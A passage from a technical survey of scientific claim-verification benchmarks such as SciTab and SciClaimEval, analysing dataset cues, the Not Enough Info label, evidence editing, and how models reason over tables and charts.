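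The claim-only probes reached an AUROC of 58.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 62.0% for InternVL3-8B and 67.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kumar and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and reported the one that scored best on the test data. The sample is also small. When they shuffled the labels, probe accuracy varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If AUROC varies by about as much, the lowest result could easily be chance. The highest is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that SciTab's claims contain a weak cue to their labels.

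Negation may be one cue to whether a SciTab claim is true. One Refuted claim is that a system called GDPL "does not obtain the most preference" against a rival, which is the kind of edit that Lu and colleagues criticised in SciFact. A model may also recognise some of SciTab's true claims from its training data, so the cue need not be in the wording.

A weak cue matters less for SciTab than it would for FEVER. Models learned FEVER's cues by training on tens of thousands of its claims. Lu and colleagues set aside only 25 SciTab claims as examples to show models, partly to keep the models from learning such cues. A cue can help a model that has not trained on the dataset only if the model already tends to label sentences with that cue as false.

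### Annotators edit the evidence

For SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues had annotators edit copies of the supporting tables and figures so that these no longer supported the claims. The annotators chose from a list of operations, which the parser table can illustrate:

- **Change cell values.** C's 69.8 becomes 63.8, so C no longer beats A out of domain.
- **Swap rows or columns.** The names A and C change places while the numbers stay where they are.
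- **Alter the table.** A new parser D with 85.0 in domain makes "C is best in domain" false.

Annotators working on a figure could flip all or part of a graph, swap legend names or category labels, or exchange one graph for another from the same paper. If the parser results were a bar chart, swapping the labels "In domain" and "Out of domain" would cut C's apparent out-of-domain lead over A from 5.8 points to 1.9. For about a third of the figures, annotators invented their own edits, such as changing the heights of bars or adding false data points.

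Each claim whose table was edited appears twice in the dataset. For example, "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain" is Supported with the original table and Refuted with the edited one. A model that reads only the claim has the same information both times. If it gives the same answer both times, it gets exactly one right, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero, no matter how revealing the wording is.

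Schuster and colleagues had used a similar idea on FEVER in 2019. For each of 239 claims with evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence. For example, "Tim Roth is an English actor" might be paired with "Tim Roth is an American actor", each with a sentence that supports it. Exchanging the evidence makes both claims false, so the 239 originals produce 956 combinations in which every claim appears once with each label. BERT, this time trained with the evidence, scored 86.2% on FEVER's own Supported and Refuted claims but 58.3% on the new material, apparently because it relied heavily on the wording of the claims.

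In that test set, every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, but in SciClaimEval only the claims do. Original tables and figures always go with Supported, and edited ones always go with Refuted, so a program that could recognise edited evidence would score close to 100% without reading the claims. Some edits may well be recognisable. For example, if the parser table had a column of averages and the annotator changed C's 69.8 but not C's average, the average would no longer match the scores. Evidence editing therefore moves the risk of cues from the claim to the evidence. Evidence alone can be informative in SciFact, where a model that saw only the abstract labelled 53.3% of examples correctly, more than the claim-only model did.

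### The 88 claims without a partner

SciClaimEval has 876 Supported examples but only 788 Refuted ones. The remaining 88 claims, 67 about figures and 21 about tables, have no Refuted version because annotators found it very difficult to edit the evidence in a way that was both logical and challenging. Ho and colleagues kept these claims with only their original evidence.

A claim that appears only once is always Supported, so its label can again be predicted without the table. A program with access to the full list of claims can find the unpaired ones by counting. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that labelled every unpaired claim Supported. Claims that are hard to refute may also share wording that a model could learn to associate with Supported, without counting.

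Unpaired claims only slightly raise the accuracy of always answering "Supported", from 50% to 52.6% on the whole dataset and to 55.1% on the figures, where more of the claims are unpaired.

Ho and colleagues consider the unpaired claims especially hard because models get very low macro-F1 scores on them. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, scored 43.1 on the 33 unpaired figure claims in the validation set. The scores are low mainly because all the unpaired claims are Supported, so F1 for Refuted is 0 and macro-F1 can't exceed 50. A score of 43.1 corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 33. The same calculation for all 88 unpaired claims gives 63 correct answers, or 72%, so they do not look exceptionally hard.

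### Which edits are hardest to catch

The table below gives pair accuracy by type of edit. The o4-mini column combines the validation and test results of Ho and colleagues. The last column gives validation results only, for Bao and colleagues' system, which combines three newer models.

| Edit | Pairs | o4-mini (%) | Bao and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: change cell values | 309 | 71.2 | 96.7 |
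| Table: swap rows or columns | 164 | 67.1 | 92.5 |
| Table: add or remove rows or columns | 14 | 50.0 | – |
| Figure: flip graph | 40 | 62.5 | 92.5 |
| Figure: swap legend | 103 | 61.2 | 88.9 |
| Figure: swap category labels | 36 | 50.0 | 80.4 |
| Figure: exchange graphs | 19 | 47.4 | 100.0 |
| Figure: other edits | 98 | 51.0 | – |

The two columns report results on different tasks. o4-mini judged each version on its own, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. The newer system compared the two versions and labelled the better-supported one Supported, so random guessing would get 50% right.

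Changed cell values are the easiest large category for both systems, and swapped category labels are among the hardest. Most other differences between the figure edits could be due to chance, because some rows contain few pairs. For example, the newer system's perfect score on exchanged graphs is based on ten pairs.

The size of the visual change does not predict the difficulty. Ho and colleagues compared edited images with the originals and found that flipping or exchanging graphs changes the image most, while swapping legends or category labels changes it least. Yet o4-mini does about as well on swapped legends as on flipped graphs, and worse on exchanged graphs.

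### Are legend swaps undetectable?

Bao and colleagues examined about 28 pairs that an earlier version of their system got wrong and attributed most of these failures to swapped legends and category labels. They consider the Refuted label correct in such cases but argue that no model could reach it from the image alone. A chart with two legend names swapped is just as coherent as the original and contains no trace of the change.

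Suppose a bar chart of the parser results shows A in blue and C in orange, and an annotator swaps the two names in the legend. The chart now shows C at 64.0 out of domain and A at 69.8. As Bao and colleagues point out, the edited chart contains no sign of the swap.

But the task is to decide whether the chart supports the claim, and a model can do that without knowing whether anyone edited the chart. The claim "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain" contradicts the edited chart. A careful reader can find C in the legend, match its colour to the bar, read off 64.0 and answer Refuted.

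Swapping A and C leaves the claim "All three parsers lose accuracy out of domain" true. The correct answer is still Supported, so the dataset's label is wrong.

If the chart is legible and the claim is clear, every legend swap either produces a chart that contradicts the claim, which a careful reader can see, or does not, in which case the claim should not be labelled Refuted. A claim about "our parser" might be impossible to check if the reader does not know which parser that is, but then the reader could not check it against the original chart either.

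The same edit can be made in a table by swapping the row names A and C. This also leaves no trace, yet the system of Bao and colleagues is right on 92.5% of the pairs with swapped rows or columns, which supports this conclusion.

Models can also often judge legend swaps correctly. The system got 56 of 63 such pairs right, compared with about 32 expected from guessing. o4-mini, which never compared the two versions, got 63 of 103 right, compared with about 26 expected from guessing. The competition's final test included about 50 pairs with swapped legends or category labels, and the team's best image-only entry got all but eight of the test's more than 430 pairs right.

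Bao and colleagues also point to a figure in which the swap changed only 0.3% of the pixels. Changing 64.0 to 94.0 in a table also affects very few pixels, but it changes what the table shows.

The remaining failures probably have more ordinary causes. Models may match a colour to the wrong name, or the label may be wrong. The team found examples of wrong labels. In one pair, the only edit made a result more statistically significant without changing the direction of the effect, so the claim still held. The organisers confirmed the three clearest cases and said they would remove them. In another pair, the edit swapped two entries in a radar chart's legend, and all three models gave both versions the same label, which either cause could explain.

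Asking people to judge claims from the edited charts alone could establish how many failures have each cause. The human check of SciClaimEval gives a first indication. Two annotators each labelled 35 figure examples and averaged a macro-F1 of 89.6, which corresponds to about four errors each. Legend and category swaps make up about a fifth of all figure examples, so readers who could not judge them would get about seven wrong in a typical sample of 35.

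## The Not Enough Info label

To label a claim Supported or Refuted, a model has to find the relevant cells and read them correctly, but for NEI it has to detect that the cells it needs are missing. For example, the parser table has no running times, so "C is faster than A" is NEI. A model that relies on matching words can easily mislabel this claim, because the table mentions both C and A.

### Definitions and shares

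In SEM-TAB-FACTS, the Not Enough Info (NEI) label is called "unknown" and covers any statement that the table neither supports nor refutes. Lu and colleagues were stricter for SciTab and accepted an NEI claim only if it was also fluent, logical and relevant to the table. For FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues had annotators mark the most relevant evidence they could find on Wikipedia, even when it was not enough to support or refute the claim. This was meant to make all three labels equally hard to predict, because a model could easily recognise NEI claims if they were the only ones without evidence.

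NEI claims make up 29% of SciTab, about 5% of FEVEROUS and 4% of SEM-TAB-FACTS. TabFact, SciVer, SciAtomicBench and SciClaimEval have none. SciTabAlign has none either, because Ho and colleagues considered SciTab's NEI claims "typically under-specified" and left them out.

The low shares of NEI claims in FEVEROUS and SEM-TAB-FACTS come from the training data, where the share is 3% in FEVEROUS and zero in the crowd-sourced part of SEM-TAB-FACTS. In both test sets, about one claim in five is NEI. Models barely learn the label from so few training examples. Given the correct evidence, one of Aly and colleagues' models reached an F1 of about 0.9 for Supported and Refuted but only 0.09 for NEI. They raised the F1 for NEI to 0.34 by creating more NEI examples, which they made by deleting a sentence or a table from the evidence for other claims.

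### Where SciTab's NEI claims come from

Lu and colleagues gave InstructGPT a table and asked it for five relevant scientific claims based on the table. To get unverifiable claims, they relied on the tendency of language models to go beyond the data they are given, and did not request such claims in the prompt.

Lu and colleagues first planned to use the output unchecked, but found that many of the claims were illogical or had nothing to do with the table. So they had students judge all 900 claims and kept 355, about 40%. Agreement between the students was 0.72 by Cohen's kappa, slightly higher than the 0.63 for counter-claims.

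They also recorded why claims were labeled NEI. The shares below are consistent with a sample of 60 claims, so they are rough. The examples are invented and refer to the parser table.

| Why the claim is NEI | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough matching evidence | 33.3 | "C is faster than A." |
| Needs knowledge of the field | 25.0 | "C beats the best parser published before it." |
| Needs information from the paper | 15.0 | "Our parser is best out of domain." |
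| Refers to another table | 11.7 | "C's lead is smaller than in Table 3." |
| Vague pronoun | 8.3 | "This is especially true of C." |
| Leaves out a detail | 6.7 | "Accuracy rises by 5.8 points." |

Claims that require knowledge of the field are hard to score. Lu and colleagues also list such knowledge among the ordinary steps for checking SciTab claims, so the correct label depends on how much outside knowledge the reader may use. A model whose training data covered the earlier parsers might answer Supported, and the benchmark would count this as an error even though the claim is true.

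Vague pronouns and missing details are faults in the sentence itself, and a model can spot them without reading the table.

### How much the third label costs

When Lu and colleagues added "not enough info" claims to SciTab in 2023, GPT-4's performance fell only slightly relative to that of people. InstructGPT's fell much more, in both macro-F1 and chance-adjusted scores.

| | Two labels | Three labels | Adjusted, two labels | Adjusted, three labels |
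|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.4 | 84.7 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 64.8 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| InstructGPT | 68.4 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The adjusted scores for InstructGPT are:

- two labels: (68.4 − 50) / (92.4 − 50) = 0.43
- three labels: (41.4 − 33.3) / (84.7 − 33.3) = 0.16

InstructGPT's raw score falls by 27 points. If its adjusted score had stayed at 0.43, its raw score on three labels would have been about 56, a fall of nearly 13 points. The other 14 points are a real loss relative to people.

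GPT-4's small loss is uncertain because the human score for three labels comes from one person who labelled 60 claims. If that person had made two or three more errors, GPT-4's two adjusted scores would be about equal. No plausible change in the human score would explain InstructGPT's fall.

The 2021 SEM-TAB-FACTS competition also scored systems with and without NEI claims. The winning system had a micro-F1 of 88.7 without them and 84.5 with them. Wang and colleagues let systems answer "unknown" in both cases, so the drop comes only from adding the claims.

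### Too cautious or too confident

GPT-4 and InstructGPT made opposite errors on SciTab. InstructGPT used the NEI label too often. Of its errors, 43.9% were Supported claims labelled NEI and 38.7% were Refuted claims labelled NEI. Only 7.4% were NEI claims labelled Supported or Refuted, which was the error GPT-4 tended to make. Macro-F1 penalises both kinds of error, so readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind a model makes.

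Newer models do better on the three-label version. Saha and colleagues measured 0.73 for Qwen-235B, which corresponds to an adjusted score of 0.77, higher than GPT-4's score on either version. They also report two-label scores, but for those a search step first had to find the table, and it found the right one only about 68% of the time. We therefore can't use those scores to tell how much harder the NEI label makes the task.

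Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *DeepSciVerify*, though with abstracts as evidence. They gave each model claims from the SciTance dataset, which are sentences that cite a paper, along with the cited paper's abstract. The F1 scores below come from 91 test claims, and the last column comes from the dataset's other 565 claims.

| Model | Macro-F1, two labels | Macro-F1, three labels | NEI claims recognised (%) |
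|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4 | 70.8 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 56 |

All four lose between 13 and 19 points. SciTance has no human score, but if we assume one of 100, GPT-4's adjusted score falls from 0.84 to 0.68 and Claude's from 0.86 to 0.61. The lower chance level therefore explains little of the drop. Human performance would probably fall too, so the loss relative to people is likely to be smaller than calculated here.

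GPT-5.4 was too cautious and labelled 33% of the Supported claims NEI, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overconfident and missed 44% of the NEI claims. GPT-4 was the most balanced of the four models, although it had been overconfident on SciTab. A model's overconfidence can therefore vary between benchmarks, and it probably depends on the prompt and the claims as well.

GPT-5.4's caution may also come partly from a stricter standard of evidence than the annotators used. An abstract rarely contains every detail of a sentence that cites the paper, so a strict reader would often answer NEI where the annotators accepted the claim.

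### Models mistake NEI claims for Supported ones

Lu and colleagues suggest that the Not Enough Info (NEI) label is hard because it is difficult to tell apart from Refuted. Only 5% of FEVEROUS claims are labeled NEI, but when two human annotators disagreed on a label, one had chosen NEI in a third of cases.

Models, however, mislabel NEI claims as Supported more often than as Refuted. Of the 131 unknown statements in the SEM-TAB-FACTS test, the systems on the official leaderboard labelled an average of 72 Supported, 16 Refuted and 43 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 34% of SciTance's NEI claims Supported and about 10% Refuted. InstructGPT missed few NEI claims, but it too labelled more of the missed ones Supported than Refuted.

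Models probably label Not Enough Info claims as supported because they treat a shared topic as support. Wang and colleagues found that the statements most systems got wrong were mainly those labeled unknown, especially when they shared words with the table. Labeling an unsupported claim as supported is the more harmful error in a tool for peer reviewers, because the claim would pass the check.

Some of the apparent confusion between NEI and Refuted may come from wrong labels. Lu and colleagues show one NEI claim that InstructGPT labelled Refuted. The claim is that participants in a word test averaged 98.2% accuracy with "standard word embeddings", which are numerical representations of words. The table lists averages of 85 and 212 correct answers out of 300 (28% and 71%) for two kinds of embedding. Neither is close to 98.2%, so InstructGPT's answer looks better than the dataset's label.

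### What models learn from easy NEI examples

A model can also learn to recognise NEI examples without judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested this on SciFact in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. They kept the Supported and Refuted examples comparable and changed only the evidence in the NEI examples. The three versions used a fixed placeholder with no content, unrelated text, and text that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it.

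Researchers trained the language model DeBERTa on different versions of the training data. They then tested it on 54 examples that came with related evidence and that two people had confirmed as Not Enough Info (NEI).

| Evidence in the NEI training examples | Test examples recognised as NEI (%) |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 22 |
| Related text with many shared words | 69 |
| Mixture of five kinds | 92 |

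The model trained on placeholders had a perfect F1 for NEI when the test also used placeholders, because it had learned only to recognise the placeholder. The model trained on unrelated text labelled 57% of the 54 examples Supported, an error that is also common on tables.

Training with placeholders can make a newer model lose its ability to recognise NEI examples. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the 54 examples without any training on the task, partly because it answered NEI too often, but it recognised 1% after the placeholder training.

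These experiments used text, but builders of table benchmarks have used similar shortcuts. The SEM-TAB-FACTS training data had no "unknown" statements, so Wang and colleagues took statements at random from other tables to train their baseline model on that label. Most of these would be about a different topic, so the model could learn to detect a change of topic instead of missing evidence.

Harder examples need human checks. Qiu and colleagues had people review 250 candidates with related evidence and found that about 11% were not valid NEI examples, for instance because the evidence supported the claim.

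### When the source gives away the label

A model may also be able to recognize NEI claims by their wording if they come from a different source than the other claims. In SciTab, the Supported and Refuted claims are both based on sentences from papers, while InstructGPT wrote the NEI claims from scratch, so a model could learn to answer NEI whenever a claim reads like InstructGPT's writing.

It is unclear how strong this cue is, because the claim-only probes that Kumar and colleagues trained on SciTab covered only Supported and Refuted claims. The models of 2023 probably didn't benefit much from the cue, since they saw at most three example claims and did poorly on NEI. The difference in style may also be smaller than one would expect from the procedure. One NEI claim in SciTab is "This is particularly true for the BIDAF model", which sounds like a sentence cut from a paper. Training a claim-only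 model to separate the NEI claims from the rest would show how strong the cue is.

*ClimateViz* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of claims about climate charts, also mixes sources. Volunteers wrote the true claims, and GPT-4o wrote the false ones and most of the NEI ones. NEI claims make up 31% of the total. GPT-4o produced many of them by making a detail less specific, such as changing "Florida" to "a coastal region". A model could learn to associate vague nouns with NEI. The change can also leave a claim true, because if Florida had a record summer, so did a coastal region. Two experts checked the claims, which should have removed the clearest of these errors.

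*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) combines SciFact with CliniFact, a dataset of claims from clinical research. The link between source and label is much stronger in this combined benchmark.

| Label | From SciFact | From CliniFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 296 | 562 |
| Contradict | 152 | 0 |
| Not Enough Evidence | 0 | 1,025 |

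A program could label claims using only the name of the dataset each one comes from. If it answered "Support" for every SciFact claim and "Not Enough Evidence" for every CliniFact claim, it would be right on 1,321 of the 2,035 claims (65%), compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label.

The three language models in the study scored between 77% and 81%. They were not trained on the benchmark, so they could not have learned this shortcut from it. But their scores for each label are still hard to interpret. Qwen3 recognised 96% of the "Not Enough Evidence" claims and 80% of the "Contradict" claims, and the difference could come from the label or from the dataset.

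The mixture also affects the study's main result. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested a cautious rule that accepts "Support" or "Contradict" only when two models agree and otherwise answers "Not Enough Evidence". No SciFact claim in the benchmark has that label, so every disagreement on SciFact becomes an error. The rule lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points on SciFact and by 1 to 3 points on CliniFact. It would probably have lowered accuracy less if both datasets had contained all three labels.

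Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the datasets may explain some of their results. They could have reduced this effect by keeping SciFact's own Not Enough Info claims, but they removed 284 claims because these had no marked evidence.

Builders can avoid claim-only cues to NEI by removing evidence instead of writing new claims. For example, "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain" is Supported with the full parser table but NEI when the out-of-domain column is removed. One team in the SEM-TAB-FACTS competition made training examples this way, by deleting a column that the statement needed. The remaining risk is that the shortened table looks incomplete, for instance because its caption still mentions the missing column.

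## Text or tables as evidence

A model checking a claim against a table has to infer the finding from the numbers alone, whereas an abstract often states it outright.

Suppose the abstract of the parser paper included the sentence "On unfamiliar text, C scores 5.8 points higher than A." To check the claim "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain", a model would have to find that sentence and recognise that it means the same as the claim. In SciFact, a system does this by selecting the sentences that bear on the claim, usually just one, and judging whether they support it. This can be difficult if the claim and the abstract use different technical terms, but it rarely involves calculation.

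With the parser table, the same claim takes about seven steps:

1. Learn from the caption that the numbers are accuracies in percent.
2. Know that higher accuracy is better, so "beats" means having the larger number.
3. Look up C's out-of-domain accuracy, 69.8.
4. Look up A's, 64.0.
5. Compare them. C's is larger, so C does beat A.
6. Subtract 64.0 from 69.8, which gives 5.8.
7. Compare this with the 5.8 in the claim. They are the same, so the claim is Supported.

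An error at any step can lead to the wrong label. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 70% of the time.

### How many steps SciTab's claims take

Lu and colleagues broke 100 SciTab claims down in this way themselves and counted 476 steps of 14 types, an average of 4.76 per claim. The longest chain had 11 steps, and 86% of the claims needed three or more. The table below groups the 14 types.

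| Group | Types and their shares (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Two numbers 19.5, same or different 5.3, rank 5.3, maximum or minimum 3.1, trend 2.9, membership of a set 2.9 | 39.0 |
| Finding | Cell value 20.6, row or column name 3.1 | 23.7 |
| Knowing | From the caption or article 12.1, expert knowledge 5.3, common sense 5.3 | 22.7 |
| Calculating | Subtraction 5.3, division 5.3, addition 4.0 | 14.6 |

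Only one in seven of the steps needed to check a claim is arithmetic. Checking the average claim also requires about one piece of knowledge that is not in the table's cells. In one example, a reader has to know that "random chance" means 50% to confirm that a score of 57.5% is 7.5 points above it.

The number of steps depends on the counting rules. The parser claim takes seven steps as counted above, but someone could reasonably merge the first comparison with the subtraction, since a positive difference already shows that C is ahead.

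Lu and colleagues give the maximum number of "reasoning hops" as 11 for SciTab, two for FEVEROUS and one for SEM-TAB-FACTS, but these figures can't all use the same unit. One SEM-TAB-FACTS statement requires comparing the n values for Hong Kong and South Korea, which takes three steps by SciTab's rules. FEVEROUS claims need 3.3 table cells on average, according to Aly and colleagues, so many of them must take more than two steps. The FEVEROUS figure may count the separate sections or articles that a reader has to combine. SciTab's claims may well be more complex, but the comparison exaggerates the difference.

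Lu and colleagues also did not measure whether claims with more steps are harder for models. They suggest annotating the whole dataset with the number of steps, which would make this test possible.

### Why writing programs did not help in 2023

Language models in 2023 often made arithmetic errors. A common remedy was program-of-thoughts prompting, in which the model writes a short Python program and the computer runs it to get the answer. Lu and colleagues expected this to help on SciTab, but the method scored 63.8 on the two-label version, while InstructGPT scored 68.1 by answering directly.

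They examined 50 claims that the method got wrong:

| Error | Share (%) | What it would look like for the parser claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 50 | The program uses 83.1 and 81.2, from the wrong column. |
| Ambiguity | 22 | The claim has "significantly better" instead of "5.8 points", and the program can't express it. |
| Calculation | 20 | The program finds that 69.8 − 64.0 is not 5.8. |
| Program | 8 | The program lacks a variable or applies the wrong operation. |

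Grounding means linking the words of a claim to the right table cells. A program can't correct a grounding error, because it does exact arithmetic on the wrong numbers. In the parser example, the program would calculate a gap of 1.9 points and label the claim Refuted.

The calculation errors came from Python, which stores most decimal numbers only approximately. It computes 69.8 − 64.0 as 5.799999999999997, so a test of whether the result equals 5.8 returns false. Rounding the result would fix these errors, but four-fifths of the failures would remain.

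Grounding may also explain why models built for tables did poorly. TAPAS and TAPEX, which were trained on TabFact, scored 50.3 and 56.1 on the two-label version, where guessing would score 50. Lu and colleagues note that most Wikipedia tables have no row headers, while scientific tables usually have both row and column headers. They also mention SciTab's longer claims as a possible cause.

### Newer methods and models

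Some later methods make grounding a separate step. Zhang and colleagues trained models to split the check into subgoals and identify the relevant cells for each one before reasoning about them. They used 350 training examples, all about machine learning. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B rose from 63.1% to 85.7% on the finance claims in their benchmark, SciAtomicBench, but only from 58.5% to 59.2% on SciTab. Qwen-2.5-14B gained more on SciTab, rising from 65.8% to 70.1%. The training probably favours SciAtomicBench, which would explain some of the difference in gains between the two benchmarks.

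*SciLens* (2026) describes a system that identifies the row, column and cell in turn. Using Qwen3-VL-30B, the system got 67.4% of table pairs right on what appears to be the SciClaimEval validation set, compared with 62.7% when Ho and colleagues prompted the same model directly. The gain is about 11 of 236 pairs, so some of it could be chance.

Saha and colleagues divided claim checking among a planner, an executor that carries out the plan, and a verifier that checks the result. On the three-label version of SciTab, this raised Llama-8B's score from 0.53 to 0.65 and Mistral-7B's from 0.49 to 0.58. But these gains depended on a different model, with 20 billion parameters, as the verifier. When the small models verified their own work, Llama-8B's score fell to 0.45 and Mistral-7B's to 0.23. The improvement therefore seems to come from the larger verifier, not from planning alone. Qwen-235B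 did slightly better without the system.

Asking a model to reason in writing has had mixed effects. The table shows macro-F1 (0 to 100) on the three-label version of SciTab.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 41.6 | 42.6 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 63.2 | 62.8 | −0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 49 | +9 |
| Llama-8B | 44 | 53 | +9 |
| Qwen-72B | 68 | 62 | −6 |
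| Qwen-235B | 70 | 73 | +3 |

The first two rows are from Lu and colleagues, and the others are from Saha and colleagues. Written reasoning helped the two small models most, but there is no steady trend with model size.

Reasoning models, which learn during training to work through a problem before answering, have improved results more than prompting has. On SciClaimEval's tables, o4-mini scored a macro-F1 of 85.4 on the validation set and 81.7 on the test set, compared with 87.9 for people. Bao and colleagues' newer system also caught nearly all the changed cell values, though it could compare the two versions of each table. Reading the correct cell in a single table is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

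### Does the type of evidence make the difference?

In the earlier results, GPT-4 had a two-label macro-F1 of 91.9 on SciTance, where the evidence is an abstract, and 78.2 on SciTab. This suggests that tables are harder, but the two datasets also contain different claims.

FEVEROUS allows a closer comparison of text and tables. In its test set, 42% of the evidence sets contain only sentences, 33% only table cells, and 24% both. Aly and colleagues tested a system that searches Wikipedia for evidence and then labels the claim, as well as versions that could use only sentences or only tables.

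| Evidence the system could use | Complete evidence found (%) | Evidence and label both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 19 | 12 |
| Tables only | 7 | 5 |
| Both | 29 | 18 |

The sentence version does more than twice as well, but it also could have settled more of the claims. Dividing each version's score by its share of the evidence sets roughly corrects for this. The sentence version found complete evidence for about 45% of the claims it could have settled (19/42), and the table version for about 21% (7/33).

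Tables were no harder than sentences once the system had the evidence. It chose the right label for about 63% of the claims with complete sentence evidence (12/19) and 71% of those with complete table evidence (5/7), though rounding makes the second figure imprecise. The difficulty was finding the right cells, since the system found only 69% of those it needed even when Aly and colleagues supplied the correct table.

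This still doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence's format, because the claims that rest on tables differ from those that rest on sentences. No study appears to have tested the same scientific claims against both a table and a prose version of the same evidence.

In the closest experiment, *Speak It Out* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) added a plain-text version of each Wikipedia table to the prompt and left the claims unchanged. The text repeats the column header next to each value, so a row of the parser table would become "Parser: C; In domain: 83.1; Out of domain: 69.8". Accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 points. However, the models still had the original table, and the added text listed the values without stating any finding.

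A full test would need three versions of the evidence for each claim. For the parser claim, these could be the table, sentences that each give one score, and a sentence stating that C leads A by 5.8 points. Comparing a model's accuracy on the first two would show how much difficulty the table's layout adds, and comparing the last two would show how much comes from finding and combining the numbers.

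### Evidence from several places

SciVer contains text, tables and charts, but its results can't be used to tell which is hardest for language models, because Wang and colleagues report them by type of reasoning and required that no claim could be settled from the text alone.

Direct claims rest on one piece of information. Parallel claims combine several separate pieces, and sequential claims use the conclusion of one step as the premise of the next. Analytical claims also require knowledge of the field. The table shows accuracy in percent.

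| | Direct | Parallel | Sequential | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 85.0 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.8 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 69.2 |

o4-mini does much worse on analytical claims than on direct ones, but for Qwen2.5-VL-72B the type of reasoning makes almost no difference. The human scores come from only ten claims of each type, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

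The number of pieces of evidence a claim needs has a more consistent effect. The models that Wang and colleagues compared were less accurate on claims that needed more pieces. A piece is one paragraph, table or chart, and the average claim needs 2.6 of them.

They also sorted 100 errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In 32% of them, the model missed relevant information it had been given. It misread a table or chart in 21%, failed to connect its reasoning steps in 17%, relied too heavily on the text in 12%, and misunderstood something about the field in 10%. The remaining 8% included calculation errors. Like the programs of 2023, the model had more trouble finding and reading the evidence than doing arithmetic.

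One of these errors concerns a claim that a system called HtmlRAG performs well and uses a particular strategy to shorten its input. A table contains the scores, and a paragraph describes the strategy. The model found the table but missed the paragraph, so it described the table as failing to connect the scores to the strategy.

### Does more context help?

Surrounding text can explain an abbreviation or identify "our method", but it also gives the model more to search through. Wang and colleagues measured this second effect by giving two models the same SciVer claims with different amounts of material.

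| Material supplied | Evidence included (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 100 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| Five pieces chosen by the best search method | 81 | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| Pieces the model judged relevant | – | 67.5 | 74.4 |
| Only the evidence marked by experts | 100 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

Removing everything except the marked evidence raised accuracy by 9.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.1 for Qwen. Both models also did better with the five search results than with the full context, although the search missed about a fifth of the evidence. Irrelevant material therefore lowered accuracy more than the missing evidence did.

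But irrelevant material explains only a small part of the models' errors. Qwen's error rate fell by about a sixth, from 29.8% to 24.7%, and its accuracy remained far below the experts' 93.8%.

For SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues compared self-contained claims with claims that need context, which they supplied. On the test set, o4-mini scored 80.3 on the first group and 76.5 on the second, but on the validation set it scored 82.8 and 83.1. Ho and colleagues conclude that the task is generally easier without context, but their comparison can't show whether context helps because the two groups contain different claims. Testing the second group both with and without context would show this.

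### The format of the table

A model can receive a table as an image or as text, and the text can be in several formats. In LaTeX, which many scientists use to write papers, C's row in the parser table would be "C & 83.1 & 69.8". SciTab stores its tables in JSON, a common data format, with the column names in one list and the cell values in another. In both formats, the model has to use the position of 69.8 to work out that it belongs under "Out of domain".

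Table formats differ between benchmarks and sometimes between studies of the same benchmark. SciVer uses screenshots, SEM-TAB-FACTS uses XML, and Saha and colleagues converted SciTab's tables to HTML. Some differences between published scores may therefore come from format.

SciClaimEval could be used to compare table formats directly, since it provides each table as an image, as JSON, and in its original LaTeX or HTML. So far, Ho and colleagues have tested models only on the images. Charts can present the same numbers as tables, but *Format Matters* (2025) finds that 12 models did worse with charts.

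Such a comparison would need accurate conversions. Ho and colleagues tried to produce the JSON with fixed rules, but too many tables had unusual layouts, so they used the language model GPT-5-nano. When they checked 100 tables by hand, the JSON did not match the original in 19 and had smaller faults, such as a missing top row of headers, in another 22. Among 100 images, only one displayed its table wrongly, and three had missing or incomplete captions.

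Even the smaller faults can matter. Suppose the parser table had a top row that labelled one pair of columns "Accuracy" and another "Speed". Without that row, a model could not determine which of the two "Out of domain" columns a claim about accuracy refers to.

If a table is faulty, a model may read it correctly and still be marked wrong. Because about a fifth of the tables have major faults, a lower score on JSON than on images would not show that JSON is harder for models to read. SciAtomicBench's finance tables carry a similar risk, because Zhang and colleagues converted them from screenshots with GPT-4-Vision.

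### When the model has to find the table

In everyday use, a checker may have to find the right table before reading it. Saha and colleagues created a harder version of SciTab that includes this step, called SciTab-OD (for "open domain"), by removing the links between claims and tables. It has 213 tables and 868 claims, each labelled Supported or Refuted. For each claim, a search program selects two tables by comparing a numerical representation of the claim's meaning with those of the tables.

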